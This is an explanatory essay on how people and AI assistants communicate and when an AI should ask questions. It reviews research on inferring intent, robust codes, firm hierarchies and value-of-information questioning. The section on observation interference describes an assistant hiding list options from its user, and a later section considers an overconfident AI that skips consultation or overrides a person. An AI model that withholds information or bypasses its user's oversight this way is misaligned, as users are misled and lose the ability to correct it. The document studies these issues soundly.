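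An AI shouldn't always take people literally. With the numbers in the table, an AI that had to choose one assumption should expect people to teach if more than 60 percent of them do.

To see how people really behave, Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty participants moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, which made eight possible combinations. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others learned that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. Milli and Dragan then had an AI infer from each route which colours were safe.

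As the theorem predicts, an AI that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than an AI that expected literal behaviour did with teachers. The AI that expected teaching also did slightly worse than the other AI with people who had a reason to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. In this experiment, then, expecting teaching did not improve the AI's performance with either group.

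Part of the explanation is that many of the people asked to teach didn't behave like teachers. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the teaching group, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with the teaching group's mixture, the accuracy of the AI that expected teaching fell by ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the other AI's hardly changed. The AI that expected teaching would still have been ahead at 90 percent, so real people must have differed from the teaching model in other ways too.

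A more accurate model of people didn't help here, and Milli and Dragan show why it may even do harm. A model's predictions can improve overall while its guesses about the person's goal get worse, because it gets better at predicting actions whose meaning was already clear and worse at interpreting ambiguous ones.

Prompts raise the same difficulty. People often leave things out because writing them down isn't worth the effort. If a manager doesn't mention an appendix, an AI that expects careful instructions may conclude that she doesn't want one, even though the omission may not reflect a preference.

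### Acting so that a teammate can see

Members of a team can also use actions as messages when each has a job to do. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published an example with two members who both want to bring an object close to zero. The first member sees exactly where the object is but incurs a penalty for moving it. The second can move it without penalty but sees its new position only through noise.

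Suppose the starting position follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The team's cost is the squared distance of the object from zero at the end, plus 0.04 times the square of the distance that the first member moves it. If both members use linear rules, the cost can't fall below about 0.96. The first member could instead move the object to 5 or −5, whichever is closer. The second member can almost always tell these two positions apart despite the noise, so it can move the object nearly all the way to zero, which lowers the cost to about 0.40.

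The first member's move hardly brings the object closer to zero, and often takes it further away, but the move is useful because her teammate can learn from it. Radner showed that linear rules are best for a team with Gaussian uncertainty and quadratic costs, assuming that no member's action affects what another member sees. Witsenhausen's example shows that the result can fail without this assumption, and the best rule for his problem is still unknown.

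### An aligned assistant that hides things

An AI that wants a person to know something may have no way to say it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) extend cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to cases where neither the person nor the AI sees everything. They ask whether an AI that shares the person's goal would ever interfere with what the person observes, which means giving the person less information than it could have given without doing the task any worse.

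In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can't tell her and can only remove versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, she picks the right one a quarter of the time when she sees the full list. If the assistant hides the other three, she always picks the right one. They prove that in some problems like this one, every optimal plan requires the assistant to hide something.

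This is compatible with the principle that more information never lowers a team's best expected payoff, because the assistant's choice of what to hide is itself informative. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, while someone who doesn't know the rule just gets less information than the full list contains. Emmons and colleagues prove that when we judge the assistant's whole rule in this way, rather than a single action, some optimal plan never involves interference.

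Hiding a product can also waste information that only the person has. Suppose two products each have one quality that only the person can see and one that only the assistant can see. The four qualities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the sum of the chosen product's two qualities. If the assistant hides nothing, the person picks the product that looks better to her, and the pair earns 1.167 on average. If the assistant hides the product that looks worse to it, but only when the difference it sees exceeds 1/3, they earn 1.216. They would earn 1.233 if they could share everything, so selective hiding recovers about three-quarters of the loss. In experiments with a similar game, Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant has more reason to hide products when it knows more that the person doesn't.

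If an assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, it never needs to hide anything from a person who responds optimally. In another example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no record of errors, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a record, her best choice is not to run it, which earns nothing. The aligned assistant therefore switches the error messages back on, even though they may reveal that its work failed, and the expected payoff rises to 0.5.

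People's mistakes can give an aligned assistant another reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues describe someone choosing between two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a full manual also gives its value. In their model, people make more mistakes when they think less is at stake. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98 percent of the time. With the manual, she picks it 99.9 percent of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

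An AI that leaves something out of a list doesn't necessarily have a different goal from the person it assists, but it may still mislead her if she doesn't know its rule. She could tell a colleague that a version of CUDA isn't available when the assistant has only hidden it. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant doesn't need to hide anything to pass on what it knows if it can send the person free and unlimited messages. An AI that can write text should therefore be able to avoid hiding things much more easily. But reading takes time and people may not understand what the AI writes, so Emmons and colleagues expect such interference to remain relevant in practice.

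### When expectations differ

Each of these inferences relies on shared expectations. Depending on the case, the receiver has to know how the two strings are related, whether the person is teaching, or what the assistant hides. Two people's codes conflict if they attach different meanings to the same word, but even people who share a vocabulary may disagree about what is likely.

Juba and colleagues start from the shortest code that two people with the same prior could use. The sender says "1" for the most likely message, "2" for the next most likely, and so on. If the sender gives two possible messages probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while the receiver gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the receiver gets every message wrong even though they almost agree.

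A more robust code requires more bits. Let α be the largest factor by which the sender's and receiver's probabilities for any meaning can differ. In Juba and colleagues' scheme, a shared dictionary lists several possible meanings for each expression. The sender chooses the shortest expression for which she considers her intended meaning more than α² times as likely as any other listed meaning. The receiver picks the listed meaning he thinks most likely. His probability for the right meaning can be lower than hers by a factor of α, and his probability for a wrong one can be higher by the same factor, so a margin of α² guarantees that he chooses correctly.

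On average, this scheme takes at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits

where H(p) is the entropy of the sender's prior. No robust scheme can do better than H(p) + log₂ α for every prior. For example, if a user could make any of about a million requests, naming one outright would take 20 bits. If her requests are predictable enough to have an entropy of 6 bits, and the AI's probabilities differ from hers by at most a factor of 4, she needs at most 12. The scheme is no use to the salesman with four pumps, who can always name the exact pump with 2 bits.

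The dictionary has to be ambiguous. If every expression meant the same thing in every context, some messages would need almost the full 20 bits even when the context made them certain. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) similarly argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient communication system will be ambiguous if the context reveals something about the meaning. A short, ambiguous prompt may therefore be sensible, as long as the AI's expectations are close enough to the user's.

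The user has to judge how close her expectations are to the AI's. Juba and colleagues assume that the sender knows α, but someone using an unfamiliar AI can only guess it, and an update to the model may change the AI's expectations without her noticing. The scheme also treats all misunderstandings as equally bad, but a user will mind more if the AI sends an email to the wrong person than if it misjudges the tone. She should leave a wider margin where a mistake would do more harm, which the scheme doesn't allow for.

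Differences in expectations can also shrink with practice. In *Signaling Under Uncertainty*, Brochhagen models people who don't share a prior but interact repeatedly, and argues that ambiguity lets them adapt their language to each other. An AI can do this only if it remembers the earlier interactions.

### Agents that draw different distinctions

Two agents may also differ in which situations they can tell apart. In the preprint *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) studies agents with different amounts of memory. Each agent groups together all the histories it doesn't have enough memory to tell apart, so an agent with more memory has more groups, and they are smaller.

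If the sender distinguishes five groups where the receiver distinguishes two, at least one of the receiver's groups must contain three or more of the sender's. A message of one bit has only two values, so it can't separate three groups. The receiver will therefore treat some histories alike that the sender wants to treat differently. If all groups are equally common, Nixon puts the threshold at

log₂(number of sender's groups) − log₂(number of receiver's groups)

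or about 1.3 bits per step in this case. In one simulated environment, the sender had 781 groups and the receiver 289, which gives a threshold of about 1.4 bits. Errors fell sharply near that rate.

When some groups are much more common than others, counting them can greatly overstate how much the sender has to send. For agents that followed good strategies in the same environment, Nixon calculates that 0.08 bits per step would be enough. A sender who ignored what the receiver already knew would need 2.39 bits per step, so nearly all the saving comes from this side information.

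The preprint contains both proofs and looser suggestions, and Nixon is careful to label them.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If messages have too few values to separate the sender's groups, some error always remains | Proved when both agents' groups come from the same history and the situations that cause confusion do occur |
| Above the threshold, errors can fall exponentially over long runs | Proved only under further assumptions, including that each step is independent of the last |
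| The amount of human feedback an AI needs grows with the gap between human and AI capacity | Suggested |
| Debates between AIs, or a chain of intermediate models, could help to bridge the gap | Suggested |

The proof behind the first row is also weaker than the theorem it supports. According to the theorem, the remaining error is at least c, the smallest difference between two intentions that the receiver might confuse. The proof shows only that the error is at least c multiplied by the probability of confusion. If c is 0.5 and confusion occurs a tenth of the time, the proof guarantees an error of at least 0.05, not 0.5. Some error remains in either case, but it may be small enough for the team to ignore.

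Nobody knows how many groups a person or a large language model distinguishes, so Nixon can't calculate a threshold for human–AI communication. Many of these distinctions may not affect the payoff, like most of the wedding planner's facts, and Nixon accepts that the threshold could be much lower if it counted only those that do.

The direction of communication is a bigger problem for the suggestion about feedback. In Nixon's theorem about alignment, the AI is the sender and the person, who has less capacity, is the receiver, as when an AI tries to explain a complicated plan to its user. Prompts and ratings instead go from the person to the AI. If the AI can already make every distinction the person makes, the formula gives a threshold of zero or less, so the theorem sets no minimum for her feedback.

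A person still has to tell such an AI what she wants. The theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes that both agents' groups come from the same history. For example, a traveller knows that she dislikes long layovers, but this may not appear in the history her AI has seen.

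## When an agent should ask

An agent that lacks a fact about its principal can often get it by asking. But a question takes up the time of whoever answers, so members of a team with a single goal can ask too many questions as well as too few. Economists have studied this trade-off in firms, where junior staff have to decide which problems to take to a senior colleague.

### Passing problems up

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models firms whose workers meet problems that each need particular knowledge to solve. When it is hard to tell who can solve a problem, workers learn to solve the most common ones and pass the rest up to experts, which economists call management by exception. If it were easy to tell, the firm could send each problem straight to the right person.

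Suppose each worker faces one problem a day and each question takes a fraction h of an expert's day. The number of workers one expert can serve, called the span, is

span = 1 / (h × share of problems passed up)

If workers pass 20 percent of their problems to an expert and h is 0.2, each worker takes up 4 percent of the expert's day, so one expert can serve 25 workers.

The firm chooses how much its workers know. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day, and problems come in four types, which make up 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the total. An expert costs 10 per day and can answer five questions in that time, so each question costs 2. Teaching a worker to solve one type costs the equivalent of 0.4 per day. Knowing the second type saves 0.6 per day in questions, which is more than the cost of teaching it, but knowing the third saves only 0.3. Workers therefore learn the two most common types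 and ask an expert about the other 20 percent of problems.

| Circumstances | Time per question (h) | Cost of learning a type | Share passed up | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 25 |
| Communication slightly cheaper | 0.15 | 0.4 | 20% | 33 |
| Communication much cheaper | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% | 20 |
| Knowledge cheaper | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% | 100 |

When communication is easier, workers have less reason to know things themselves, so they refer more decisions to experts. Easier learning has the opposite effect, and it always increases the number of workers per expert. Easier communication may increase or reduce that number, because each worker asks more questions but each question takes less of the expert's time.

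Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, illustrate the two effects with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they couldn't reach their governments in time, but now mostly take instructions. Nurses can now treat many complaints that used to need a doctor, because medical information is easier to look up.

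### Evidence from factories

To test the model, Bloom and colleagues used data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. A separate commercial survey recorded each firm's technology. The researchers used enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which gives managers current figures on orders, stocks and finances, as a sign that knowledge was easier to acquire, and intranets (internal computer networks) as a sign that communication was easier.

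Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP software, and about that much less in firms with intranets. Where production workers had software that helped them design and make parts, they had more autonomy and their managers had more direct reports. Workers also had less autonomy in firms with intranets, but that difference was not statistically significant.

ERP software and intranets have opposite effects on plant managers' autonomy, as Garicano's model predicts, and this is the most informative part of the evidence. If ERP software mainly gave plants a common code, as Crémer and colleagues might expect, it would increase autonomy, but an intranet that helped plants coordinate directly would increase it too. If headquarters let plant managers decide only because it lacked their information, both technologies should reduce autonomy.

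The effects are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if 20 percentage points more firms had ERP software, plant managers' autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. They still consider this substantial, because it matches the effect of a 38 percent rise in the proportion of graduates.

Firms that were already decentralized might also have been more likely to buy the software. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, is based. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP software, and their plant managers had more autonomy. This supports a causal effect, but it is better evidence for the effect's direction than for its size, because the estimate based on distance is about ten times the simple association and very imprecise (1.9 standard deviations with a standard error of 1.1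 in the sample that includes multinationals).

### AI in the hierarchy

An AI in such a firm could ask questions or answer them. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI agents to an economy of workers and experts. They call an AI autonomous if it can do production work as well as give advice, and non-autonomous if it can only give advice. A basic AI knows as much as a typical worker, and an advanced one knows as much as an expert.

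| Type of AI | What changes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and basic | AI does routine work, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve | The most knowledgeable gain, and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Autonomous and advanced | AI also answers questions from less knowledgeable people | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
| Non-autonomous | AI only answers people's questions | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

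The least knowledgeable people lose from basic autonomous AI because they compete with it for routine work and because the best experts switch from helping them to supporting the AI. They then have to take their questions to someone who knows less. Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so a rule restricting AI to giving advice would help the people who know least but reduce output.

This model describes a whole economy in which people compete for wages and don't share one payoff. But its assumption that computing power is plentiful compared with human time also matters for a team. Suppose an AI agent completes 100 tasks a day and asks its supervisor about 2 percent of them, and each question takes her three minutes. The agent takes up six minutes of her day, so she can supervise 80 such agents in eight hours. If the agents become twice as fast and ask about the same share of tasks,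 she can supervise only 40, and the total number of tasks completed stays the same because her time is the limit.

Ide and Talamàs assume that whoever can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. People and AI systems don't fit this assumption well. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows each to solve problems that the other can't, and finds that a hierarchy then also helps to sort problems. For example, suppose an AI can solve 60 percent of problems and a person can solve 50 percent, including 20 percent that both can solve. If the AI tries every problem first and passes on its failures, the person can solve 75 percent of those, because the AI has already solved most of the problems that she can't.

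A user and her AI assistant are in a similar position. The AI may know far more than she does about airlines and fares, but it has to ask her how she feels about layovers.

### The value of a question

For a single agent, the trade-off leads to a simple rule: ask if the answer would improve the expected result by more than the question costs. This expected improvement is the value of information. To calculate it, the agent compares the best it can do now with the best it can do after each possible answer:

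value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (best expected payoff after that answer) − (best expected payoff now)

Suppose a manager tells her AI assistant to "send the report to Chris", but she has one colleague called Chris in finance and another in sales. Based on her earlier emails, the assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that she means Chris in finance and 0.3 that she means Chris in sales. Sending the report to the wrong person causes a loss of 10. Without asking, the assistant should send it to Chris in finance, with an expected loss of 3. If she always answers correctly, asking removes this loss, so the question is worth 3.

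If she answers in a hurry and is right only 90 percent of the time, the question is worth 2. When she names finance, the AI's probability for finance rises from 0.7 to about 0.95. When she names sales, its probability for sales rises from 0.3 to about 0.79. The AI should follow her answer either way, so it makes a mistake one time in ten and the expected loss is 1. If she were right 70 percent of the time or less, no answer could change what the AI should do, so the question would be worth nothing.

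Whether an agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as its confidence, so asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level will often be a mistake. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure and an error would reduce the team's payoff by 10. A perfect answer is then worth 0.5. If an error would reduce the payoff by 100, the same answer is worth 5 at the same level of confidence. When asking a question reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should ask in the second case but not in the first.

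As with the pump firm's messages, the number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to its value. The manager's answer about Chris carries 0.88 bits and is worth 3. Her choice between two equally likely fonts carries 1 bit but is worth only 0.5 if the wrong font means a loss of 1.

### Testing the rule on language models

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned this rule into a procedure for language models. The model lists the things a user might want and gives each a probability. It then considers several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, predicts how the user might answer each one, and estimates how those answers would change its probabilities. If the value of the best question outweighs the burden of asking it, the model asks it and repeats the process; otherwise, it acts.

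Dong and colleagues tried the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The models had to guess an animal from a list of 100, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a person would choose, and buy a product based on a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal earned 1. The table shows GPT-4.1's results for flights and shopping, before subtracting the cost of the questions.

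| Method | Flight score | Questions asked | Shopping score | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.17 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Let the model judge when to ask | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Always ask four questions | 0.36 | 4 | 0.63 | 4 |
| Value-of-information rule (cost of 0.01 per question) | 0.36 | 1.49 | 0.63 | 2.95 |

The rule did as well as always asking four questions, with fewer interruptions. When Dong and colleagues raised the cost of a question to 0.05, the model asked roughly half as many questions about flights (0.82 per task) and fewer about shopping (1.74 per task). The workers in Garicano's model would also ask fewer questions if communication cost more.

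The second row gives some idea of whether a model detects missing information without a formal procedure. GPT-4.1 asked less than one question per task and gained little from asking. In the animal game it asked too many questions, about 18, and was right 68 percent of the time, while the rule needed only 12 to be right 76 percent of the time. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better when to ask.

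One pair of games shows how the stakes changed the model's behaviour. In the animal game, the rule ended the questioning around the eighth question, when the model had guessed the right animal but was only 55 percent confident. A method that waited for 90 percent confidence would have continued to the 17th. In the medical task, the model reached 90 percent confidence in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The rule continued the questioning because a mistake would be serious, and after the 13th question the model had changed its diagnosis. Dong and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the rule prevents such mistakes.

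Their results are less consistent than their summary suggests. They report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but in their detailed figures a simpler method scored higher in at least four, twice by a small margin. The largest reported advantage, 1.36 points, is for Gemini at a cost of 0.05 per question, but another set of results for the same model, game and cost implies an advantage of only 0.26.

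When each question lowered the score by 0.20, Gemini scored −0.96 using the rule, while never asking would have scored zero. An agent that asks only worthwhile questions shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, as long as the probabilities it uses are right. Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' confidence was less accurate for diseases than for animals.

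Another weakness of the procedure is that it looks only one question ahead. Suppose an AI is deciding whether two colleagues can share a car from the airport, and each is equally likely to arrive at either of two terminals. Learning one colleague's terminal doesn't change the odds that the terminals match, so asking about it seems worthless, even though learning both terminals would give the answer. An AI that values each question separately would therefore never ask about the first terminal, though it could still get the answer if it thought to ask whether the terminals are the same.

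An agent also can't judge the value of a question it hasn't thought of. Dong and colleagues wanted to test when a model should ask, so they limited the possible questions and actions, which avoided most of this difficulty. The agent in Anthropic's trial that bought its user a duplicate of his snowboard could have asked whether he already owned one, but only if it had considered the possibility.

### An agent that is certain never asks

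The rule is a problem for people who want an AI to consult them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI that shares a person's goal. It can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or consult her, in which case she approves the proposal or stops it. They prove that if consulting has any cost, an AI that is certain of her wishes never consults her, even if she never makes a mistake. The AI already knows what she would decide, so consulting her can't improve the result.

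An uncertain AI consults a person if the expected gain is at least as large as the cost of asking. Suppose the AI expects its proposal to be worth 1 more than doing nothing, and its uncertainty about this difference follows a bell curve. If the person never makes mistakes, consulting her keeps the AI from carrying out the proposal when it would do harm.

| Standard deviation of the AI's uncertainty | Expected payoff if it acts | Expected payoff if it consults her | Most it should pay to consult |
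|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.15 | 1.15 |

If the AI really does know what she wants, the team loses nothing when it doesn't ask her. But an AI can be overconfident. In the example with two colleagues called Chris, suppose the AI gives the Chris in finance a probability of 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.7. It then values a perfect answer at 0.1, so it doesn't ask if asking causes a loss of 1. The team's expected loss is 3, when asking would have reduced it to 1.

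Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that an AI should track its uncertainty about a person's preferences. In 1,000 simulations, they had an AI learn someone's preferences from 30 choices, some of which were mistakes. An AI that kept only its best estimate never consulted the person, while versions that also represented their uncertainty did. Representing uncertainty makes consultation possible, but that uncertainty still has to be realistic.

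They also advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalize an AI for sending messages. But answering questions takes people's time, and an AI that ignored this would ask about every small doubt. A person could instead require approval for certain actions, such as payments above some amount, however confident the AI is. She would answer some unnecessary questions, but she would also catch mistakes that an overconfident AI wouldn't ask about.

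### Asking, drafting or handing over

Instead of asking, an uncertain AI could act on the more likely interpretation, take a step that the person can reverse, or leave the decision to her.

With the report for Chris, the AI could save the email as a draft addressed to finance. Suppose the manager needs 0.2 units of time to check the draft and 1 unit to correct it, and she notices a wrong address four times out of five. A question takes 1 unit of her time, and she answers correctly 90 percent of the time. If the AI leaves the whole email to her, she spends 4 units and makes no mistakes.

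| What the AI does | Total expected loss if a mistake costs 10 | Total expected loss if a mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the report to finance | 3 | 30 |
| Asks which Chris she means | 2 | 11 |
| Prepares a draft for her to check | 1.04 | 6.44 |
| Leaves the email to her | 4 | 4 |

When a mistake causes a loss of 10, the draft is best because the AI's first guess is usually right and she can correct a wrong one with little loss. When a mistake causes a loss of 100, even a small chance that she misses the wrong address adds a large expected loss, so she should write the email herself. If she always answered questions correctly, asking would be best at the higher stakes, with a loss of only 1.

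A draft can also reveal a preference she couldn't have described in advance, such as how formal a letter should be. But drafts and other provisional steps help only if she can reverse them. An AI can restore a deleted file from a backup, for example, but it can't undo sending an email that the recipient has already read.

Handing over a decision also differs from asking for information. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the person's decision is final, so the AI must follow it even when she is wrong. If the AI's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2, as in the third row of the earlier table, and her judgement of the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 4, handing over the decision lowers the expected payoff from 1 to about 0.94. An AI that only asked for her opinion could go ahead despite a "no" and still expect a payoff of 1.

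However, this comparison leaves out any value people place on making their own decisions. It also depends on the AI correctly estimating how often she makes mistakes. An AI that underestimates her judgement will override her when it shouldn't.

### When people answer badly or get tired

People may often not know the answers to an AI assistant's questions. A traveller may have no idea how long a layover she would accept to save $200. The value-of-information rule accounts for this if the AI realistically estimates how reliable her answer will be, since an unreliable answer is worth little. The AI can also ask something easier, such as which of two actual flights she prefers.

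Even then, she may find the flights hard to compare. But as with the employer judging job applicants, most of her mistakes will do little harm. In one model that Benavoli and colleagues use, her judgement of each option has a random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 1, she picks the better option about 98 percent of the time when it is worth 3 more than the other, and about 53 percent of the time when it is worth only 0.1 more.

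This is less reassuring when she has conflicting wants, such as saving money and getting home to her children. She might pick the cheap flight today and the early one tomorrow, even though the difference matters a great deal to her. Benavoli and colleagues show that an AI may mistake her conflict for random error if she has to choose one. They recommend letting people leave two options unranked. The AI could then explain the trade-off or wait until she has decided.

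The other complaint is that questions are tiring. Dong and colleagues assume that every question costs the same. They call this a simplification and note that the rule works with other costs. Suppose four questions would improve the result by 3, 2, 1.2 and 0.8 in turn. If each costs 0.7, the AI should ask all four. If the user is losing patience, so that the first costs 0.7, the second 1.4 and the third 2.1, it should stop after two.

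An AI can put several questions in one message so that it interrupts a person only once. But then it can't use the first answer to choose the next question, and the person may have to answer some questions that their other answers make irrelevant.

An AI agent can also save its questions for information that will stay useful. Suppose a question about a manager's taste would improve each weekly report by 0.5, and the burden of asking is 3 on the same scale. The question isn't worth asking for a single report, but if the agent remembers the answer, the benefit equals the burden after six reports. The rule that Dong and colleagues tested counts only the benefit to the current task, so an agent following it would never ask this question.

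Some users will ignore a question or prefer not to answer it. If the manager answers only half the time, a question worth 3 is worth 1.5 on average, but she still has to read it every time. Dong and colleagues think people should always be able to decline, especially because useful questions may concern private matters such as symptoms. If she declines, the AI must act on its best guess, prepare something she can change, or leave the task to her.
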